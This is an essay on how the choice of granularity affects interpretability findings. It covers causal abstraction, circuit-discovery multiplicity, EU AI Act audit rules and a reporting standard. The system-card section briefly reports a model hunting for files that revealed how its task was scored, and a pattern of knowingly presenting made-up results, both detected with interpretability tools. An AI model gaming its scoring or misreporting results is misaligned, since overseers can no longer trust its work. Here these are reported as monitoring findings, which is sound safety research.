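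Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. He had already acknowledged in his 2016 paper that a coarse model changes the distribution of interventions, and he treats this change as the source of the gain. He compares it to a noisy communication channel, which carries more information if the sender uses only signals that the receiver can tell apart. He adds that nature may supply interventions with a suitable distribution. This position is coherent, but it makes the best level depend on the distribution as well as the system. For a language model, a reasonable choice would be the distribution of internal states that occur on real texts, and the preferred granularity could then differ between poetry and code.

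Hoel (2025) revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, partly in response to such criticism. The new score can be written as the information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Hoel reports that gains appear even when both levels use the distribution observed in the running system. This doesn't fully answer Aaronson, because in the four-state example the gain now comes from dividing the same information by a smaller maximum. With the matching distribution in the first row of the table, both levels carry 0.81 bits, but the fine level scores 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 and the coarse level scores 0.81/1 = 0.81.

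Hoel also drops the idea of a single best level in the revision, and this change matters more for granularity. He now follows a path from the finest description to a coarse one and credits each step with the amount it adds to the score. In one eight-state system, most of the total came from the finest and coarsest levels. In a similar system with some intermediate structure, the gains were spread more evenly. Several levels of the same system can therefore contribute to the score.

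However, the result depends on the path, and there are many possible paths. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) treats every way of grouping a system's states as a possible coarse-graining. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140, so an exhaustive search is infeasible for a neural network. Most networks are also deterministic once their input is fixed, which rules out gains from removing randomness. A coarse level could still score higher under the 2016 measure if many fine states have the same effect. Hoel gives the example of six deterministic logic gates whose EI rises from 2.43 bits to 3 bits after grouping.

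### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction takes a different approach. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four inputs, in which the network has to compute

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test it, a researcher needs an *alignment map*, which specifies where in the network's activations each intermediate result is stored.

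The test is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct answer is "false". The researcher runs the network on this input but replaces the activations that supposedly store the left result with those from an input whose left pair doesn't match. If the algorithm and the map are right, the network should now answer "true", as it would if neither pair matched. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

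Causal abstraction sets a demanding standard for a coarse description, because intervening on the algorithm and intervening on the network must lead to the same result, in addition to the two agreeing in ordinary use. How demanding it is in practice depends on which alignment maps are allowed. The strictest maps assign each intermediate result to its own set of neurons. Most recent work allows linear maps, which can assign a result to a set of directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear maps of any complexity.

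Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the maps are unrestricted. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the input from the activations and supply new activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers, but algorithms with very different numbers of parts can do so. Without limits on the map, passing the test is therefore no evidence for any particular granularity.

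Sutter and colleagues found this problem in practice with language models from the Pythia family. They used texts in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100% accuracy, although they could not do the task at all. With a linear map, the model with 410 million parameters came close to 100% only after full training.

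The type of map also changed where a variable seemed to be. In a small network trained on the matching task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the intermediate results were no longer available there. Nonlinear maps showed no such difference between layers.

Causal abstraction can still be useful despite these results. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. One candidate algorithm, which copied the first input before computing the answer, stayed at about 50% even with the nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues tried. Linear maps also clearly distinguished trained models from untrained ones. But some networks seem to store information nonlinearly, and there is no agreed rule for how complex a map may be, so the analyst has to choose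 that too.

### Rival explanations and nested ones

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

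- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly alone. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.
- Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect alignments, with some for each algorithm.

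As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not remove the problem.

Some of these explanations may differ only slightly, for example by one redundant connection, so the totals may overstate how many distinct explanations there are. The networks are also tiny, and a language model trained on varied data might have fewer valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still much simpler than a language model. Even so, the two algorithms with perfect alignments show that more than one algorithm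 can pass the test.

It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that networks have several levels. Two descriptions can both be true because one is a coarser version of the other, or they can be rivals at the same granularity. XOR illustrates the difference. One algorithm computes OR and AND, and outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either holds:

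| Inputs | OR | AND | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each algorithm has two intermediate values. The OR and AND values are the same for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), but differ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The other algorithm's values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but differ between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Merging states in one description therefore can't produce the other, so they are rival descriptions. But merging states in either one gives the coarser description "computes XOR", which is true whichever algorithm the network uses.

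Méloux and colleagues set out to find competing explanations. They fixed the behaviour to be explained and the way of simplifying it, and they accept that explanations at different levels of abstraction can coexist. Their result is therefore evidence against a unique set of parts, but it has little bearing on whether a network has a privileged granularity. All the good explanations of a network could have parts of about the same size but differ in what those parts are, as may be the case with parameter decomposition.

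Nested descriptions can also differ in the kind of question they answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that each of Marr's three levels needs its own tools. For a cash register, the goal is addition, the algorithm may use decimal or binary, and the implementation may use gears or silicon chips. Behavioural experiments are suited to finding what a system computes, and circuit interventions to finding which components matter.

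These levels differ from granularities, because a description of the implementation can be coarse or fine. The levels constrain one another, since an algorithm has to produce the observed behaviour and the network's components have to be able to carry it out. But evidence at one level isn't enough to establish a claim at another. For instance, finding neurons that encode whether a subject is singular or plural doesn't show that the network first locates the subject and then chooses the verb to match.

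## What an interpretability audit should report across granularities

An interpretability audit examines the inside of a model to support a claim about it, such as that a recruitment system doesn't penalise career breaks. Other people then rely on the claim, usually without repeating the analysis. The decomposition behind it is therefore good enough only if a second competent analyst who studies the same model would reach a compatible conclusion. In a large test on one small model, most pairs of analyses did not reach compatible conclusions. Auditors can't make every finding independent of granularity, but they can report which ones depend on it.

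Different conclusions can be compatible. One analyst might attribute the choice of a vowel after "an" to six neurons, and another to the layers that contain them. Both would be right, but an analyst who attributed it to entirely different layers would contradict them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because of their experimental methods.

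### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often reasonable analyses of GPT-2 small disagree. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The study is a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in psychology in 2016. In this method, the researcher analyses the data using many combinations of defensible choices and reports how the conclusion varies.

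Each analysis searched for a circuit, in this case a subset of the model's 32,491 connections between components. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published software:

- the discovery method;
- the way of ablating the rest of the model;
- the altered texts that supply replacement activations;
- the metric for judging a circuit;
- the threshold that determines its size;
- the wording of the prompts;
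- the random sample of prompts.

One of the seven discovery methods didn't run, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a regulator might receive. The statement named the layers where the circuit was mainly located (early, middle or late) and described its size as sparse, moderate or distributed.

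The *flip rate* is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produce a particular statement, and the sum is over the statements. Suppose six of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and one to middle layers. Of the 90 ordered pairs of analyses, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 agree and 54 disagree, so the flip rate is 54/90 = 0.6.

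Mahale calls a claim *filable*, meaning reliable enough to file with a regulator, if

π* ≥ 1 − α,

where π* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement and α is the tolerance for disagreement. In the example π* is also 0.6, so the claim is filable only at a tolerance of 0.4 or more. Mahale considered tolerances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 0.73 and π* was 0.41. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, from 28% of the analyses, attributed it to a sparse circuit in late layers. The circuits also differed, and the median pair shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit.

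Agreeing on one choice in advance would still leave the flip rate high. Fixing the metric, which had the most influence, lowered it only to 0.59, and fixing the sample of prompts hardly changed it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) sensibly proposes treating circuit discovery as a statistical estimate, but error bars based only on resampled prompts would have been misleadingly small here.

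### Vaguer statements and larger circuits

An auditor could try to avoid disagreement by making vaguer statements. Mahale tested this with statements for two audiences, each at three levels of detail. Statements for a person overseeing the system begin with the layers, and those for a person affected by its decisions begin with the part of the input that mattered most.

| Audience | Different statements (k) | Flip rate | Ceiling, 1 − 1/k | Flip rate as a share of the ceiling | Most common statement |
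|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 79% | 73% |
| Overseer | 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 86% | 48% |
| Affected person | 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 88% | 49% |
| Affected person | 8 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 77% | 48% |
| Overseer | 9 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 82% | 41% |
| Overseer | 12 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 84% | 41% |

The flip rate falls from 0.77 with twelve statements to 0.40 with two, but two analyses are also more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer statements to choose from. With k statements, the highest possible flip rate is about 1 − 1/k, which occurs when all k are equally common. All six flip rates are between 77% and 88% of that maximum, with no clear trend. Coarser wording therefore raises agreement mainly by making chance agreement more likely. None of the six cases is filable, even at a tolerance of 0.2.

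Very large circuits agree for a similar reason. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, but even 1,000 connections picked at random touch all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLPs. The program can describe such circuits in only one way, so their agreement is not evidence about the mechanism.

These circuits also distort the overall result. Mahale's counts imply that they account for 2,692 of the 3,107 analyses behind the most common statement, which is about early layers. About 68% of the remaining 4,869 analyses point to late layers. The contradiction between early and late layers is therefore weaker than it first seems, although 68% is still too low for a filable claim.

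Circuit size also affects how discovered circuits compare with random ones. Over the whole collection, discovered circuits had a flip rate of 0.73, and random circuits of the same sizes had a rate of 0.68. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones. Without the two largest sizes, where everything agrees, the rates were about 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.70 for random ones. The discovery methods detect something about the model, but too little to determine where the behaviour is located.

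The disagreement matters more because the circuits do not seem to be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Mahale compared which sentences each circuit completed correctly and found agreement barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. It gives every combination of choices equal weight, though some may be better than others. One metric supplied 52% of the circuits because most circuits failed under the other three. The 73% figure therefore describes this set of analyses, and working researchers might disagree more or less often. Filability measures only agreement, so a wrong claim can pass.

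### What the law requires

Mahale based the statements on the European Union's AI Act. In the current text on the European Commission's website, Article 11 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's "general logic" and the measures that help organisations using the system interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

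None of these provisions mentions circuits or sets a level of detail. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic without any mechanistic interpretability, so Mahale's result matters for compliance only if a provider relies on such evidence. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision. By that standard, telling a person refused a loan which facts in the application counted against them would be more useful than giving them a list of layers.

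The documentation rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It did so partly because the technical standards were late.

The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 86*. But the regulation postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before December 2027. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office demand explanations of the systems it supervises and appoint outside auditors. These auditors would need to know how far an explanation depends on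 the provider's settings.

### What system cards disclose

AI developers publish some interpretability evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It used the autoencoder's latents to search training transcripts for signs of deception and other problems. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model looked for files that would reveal how its task was scored.

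The card's description of the method gives the layer but not the number of latents or how many are active at once. Both numbers affect how to interpret an inactive latent. In a large, sparse dictionary, narrower latents may have absorbed some of the cases that a broad "manipulation" latent would otherwise cover, so the broad latent's inactivity would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic did vary how strongly it amplified or suppressed a latent. Suppressing a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to hunt for login credentials, but so did amplifying it, because the model then tended to refuse the task. Testing only one strength could have been misleading about what the latent does. Individual latents' effects also often changed during the later stages of training, so a finding from one snapshot may not hold for the released model.

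Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead uses a tool that translates the model's activations at single tokens into sentences, and a Claude-based investigator that looks for thoughts the model did not express. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, such as knowingly presenting made-up results, and people reviewed the groups. The number of groups is also a granularity. The card describes ten of the patterns but reports no comparison with a finer or coarser grouping. This omission matters less than it would in an audit that examined only the model's internals, because the card's main conclusions also rest on extensive tests of behaviour.

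Outside reviewers depend on what system cards disclose. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the transparency and verifiability of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. A reviewer who only reads the cards can't tell whether a finding would hold at a different dictionary size unless the developer reports it.

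Interpretability audits have no common reporting format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability methods on five criteria: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can understand the results. Stability comes closest to covering granularity, but a method can return the same parts on every run at one granularity setting and still return different parts when that setting changes.

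### A reporting standard

Lan and colleagues point to biology, where a standard called MIAME specifies the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. An interpretability audit could meet a similar minimum for granularity by reporting seven things:

1. *How the analysis defines its parts.* This includes the elements, the links between them and what the method tries to preserve. As Lange and colleagues found, different links give different clusters, so "the network's clusters" is ambiguous without this information.

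2. *Every setting tried, with the number of parts at each.* The list should include failed runs, because in Mahale's study the failures explain why one metric supplied half the circuits. It should also show how similar the parts are at neighbouring settings, since the parts can change while their number stays the same.

3. *Stability compared with a null model.* The comparison should be between parts of equal size. Without that restriction, Mahale would have concluded that random circuits are more stable than discovered ones.

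4. *Causal tests at each granularity.* An auditor who ablated neurons only one at a time would have missed the group that promotes vowels after "an".

5. *How the parts at one granularity relate to those at the next.* A simple measure is the largest share of a fine part that lies inside a single coarse part. If 11 of a part's 12 neurons fall in the same coarse part, the share is 92%. High shares throughout suggest nested levels, but only if they are well above those for random parts. A coarse part that holds half the network's neurons would contain about half of a random fine part anyway.

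6. *Coverage and remainder.* The groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found left most texts unexplained, so finding no group for some behaviour would be very weak evidence that the model lacks it. For sparse autoencoders, Lan and colleagues recommend checking how often a latent fails to activate when its concept is present.

7. *Which conclusions hold at every setting and which at only some.* A finding that appears at one setting may still be real, since no single setting in the search by Shilov and colleagues was enough to find all the useful groups. But a reader should know that another analyst could easily miss it.

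Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Auditors could report all seven items and still ask the wrong question or use unsuitable texts.

### A specimen report

The following report is invented, including the model, the finding and all the numbers. It concerns a language model that scores job applications. The "penalty" is the average drop in score when an application mentions a career break, compared with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

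| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Finding | One group of neurons causes most of the penalty for career breaks |
| Definition of parts | MLP neurons, linked if they affect the same scores and grouped with the Constant Potts Model. Attention blocks not divided |
| Settings | Six values of γ, chosen before the analysis. No failed runs |
| Null model | For ablation, the most effective of equally many random groups with the same sizes and layers. For stability, the same search with shuffled links, where less than 10% of a group returned at any setting |
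| Relation between granularities | All 29 neurons at γ = 128 belong to the group of 31 at γ = 64. At γ = 256 they split into groups of 12, 9 and 8, which together still account for 61% of the penalty |
| Coverage | 62% of the penalty at γ = 64, with 38% unexplained |
| Holds at all six settings | Ablating one group reduces the penalty more than ablating any of the random groups |
| Holds from γ = 16 to γ = 128 | One group causes more than half of the penalty |
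| Holds only at γ = 256 | Separate groups respond to parental leave, illness and unemployment |

The table below shows the results at each setting. Its fourth column gives the average share of the group's neurons that the invented auditors found again when they repeated the search on new applications.

| γ | Groups in the model | Neurons in the career-break group | Neurons that return | Penalty removed by ablation | Penalty removed, best random group |
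|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 210 | 340 | 71% | 66% | 22% |
| 32 | 460 | 96 | 74% | 64% | 9% |
| 64 | 900 | 31 | 95% | 62% | 5% |
| 128 | 1,700 | 29 | 94% | 61% | 5% |
| 256 | 2,900 | 12 | 68% | 24% | 4% |
| 512 | 4,100 | 5 | 52% | 9% | 4% |

An auditor using only γ = 512 would have found five neurons responsible for 9% of the penalty, and might have concluded that the rest was spread thinly through the model. At γ = 16 alone, the same auditor would have attributed the penalty to 340 neurons, most of which add almost nothing. The full table suggests a group of about 30 neurons, because that group barely changes between γ = 64 and γ = 128 and is recovered most reliably at those settings. But these are only two neighbouring settings, so a careful auditor would test a few more values between and around them.

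The auditors picked the career-break group because it had the largest effect out of hundreds or thousands of groups. The largest effect among that many random groups will also look impressive, so using a single random group for comparison in the last column would exaggerate the evidence.

The employer also couldn't use the report to claim that removing the 31 neurons would make the system fair to people with career breaks, because 38% of the penalty would remain.

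### Cost

Running an analysis at many settings can take a lot of compute, but some settings take far less to vary than others. Mahale's 15,840 combinations required only 1,320 discovery runs, because the metric and the threshold apply to circuits that a run has already ranked. The metric was also the most influential choice. An auditor with limited compute could therefore start by varying choices that don't require new discovery runs.

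Sparse autoencoders are harder to report on at several granularities because each dictionary size normally requires new training. Matryoshka training produces dictionaries of several sizes in one longer run, but it changes which latents the autoencoder learns, so it doesn't show what separately trained dictionaries would contain.

An auditor could also try fewer settings. In the search by Shilov and colleagues, the best three settings did nearly as well as all 14. But they identified those three only after running the others, so an auditor who picks three in advance will probably do somewhat worse. A reasonable minimum for a small audit is the main setting plus one clearly coarser and one clearly finer. Three settings are enough to show that a conclusion is fragile, but not to establish a plateau.

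### Selective reporting

A large sweep gives an auditor more chances to find a convenient result. If each of six settings had an independent 5% chance of producing a false finding, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Results at neighbouring settings are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but real sweeps may involve many more settings and thousands of parts, which would raise it.

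The best protection is to decide on the settings, the tests and the wording of possible conclusions before seeing any results. Mahale did this publicly and wrote an abstract in advance for each of the two possible outcomes. Testing the parts on new texts, as Shilov and colleagues did, also helps, because a group of parts that passed by luck on one set of texts will often fail on another.

Even if auditors publish everything, they can still choose the sweep to suit the conclusion. Suppose seven of ten settings support a claim, which gives a π* of 0.7. Adding ten more settings from the range where the claim holds raises π* to 0.85, and the claim can then be filed at a tolerance of 0.2. The length of a plateau has the same weakness. Mahale's protocol requires a citation for each option, which makes padding harder but doesn't determine how closely to space the values of γ. A regulator could prescribe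 the settings or let a second party choose them.

### Fixing the granularity by purpose

A more fundamental objection is that an audit doesn't need to examine many granularities, because its purpose determines the right one. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs parts small enough to ablate without side effects. Someone monitoring a model for deception may prefer a few broad signals that rarely miss a case. Greenspan and colleagues likewise hope that future tools will provide a "safety relevant cutoff", beyond which auditors could ignore finer detail.

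Mahale's results give this view some support. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowered the flip rate from 0.73 to 0.27, far more than fixing any of the seven choices did. Part of that drop comes from very large circuits, which agree trivially, but using a common circuit size would still remove one source of conflicting reports.

However, an audit's purpose rarely determines a setting. An auditor who wants to detect deception still doesn't know whether to use a dictionary of 16,000 latents or one of a million. Even when the purpose favours a certain size of part, the finding may disappear at a slightly different setting. If one group of neurons causes a penalty at γ = 64 but not at γ = 60 or 70, an engineer has reason to doubt the finding, whatever the purpose of the audit.

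An audit's purpose is a good basis for choosing the report's main granularity, and the auditor should state that choice before running the analysis. Results at other granularities then serve as a check on the main finding. The range to check also depends on the purpose, since an engineer who can test an edit directly on the model needs less reassurance from neighbouring granularities than a regulator who has to decide from the report alone.
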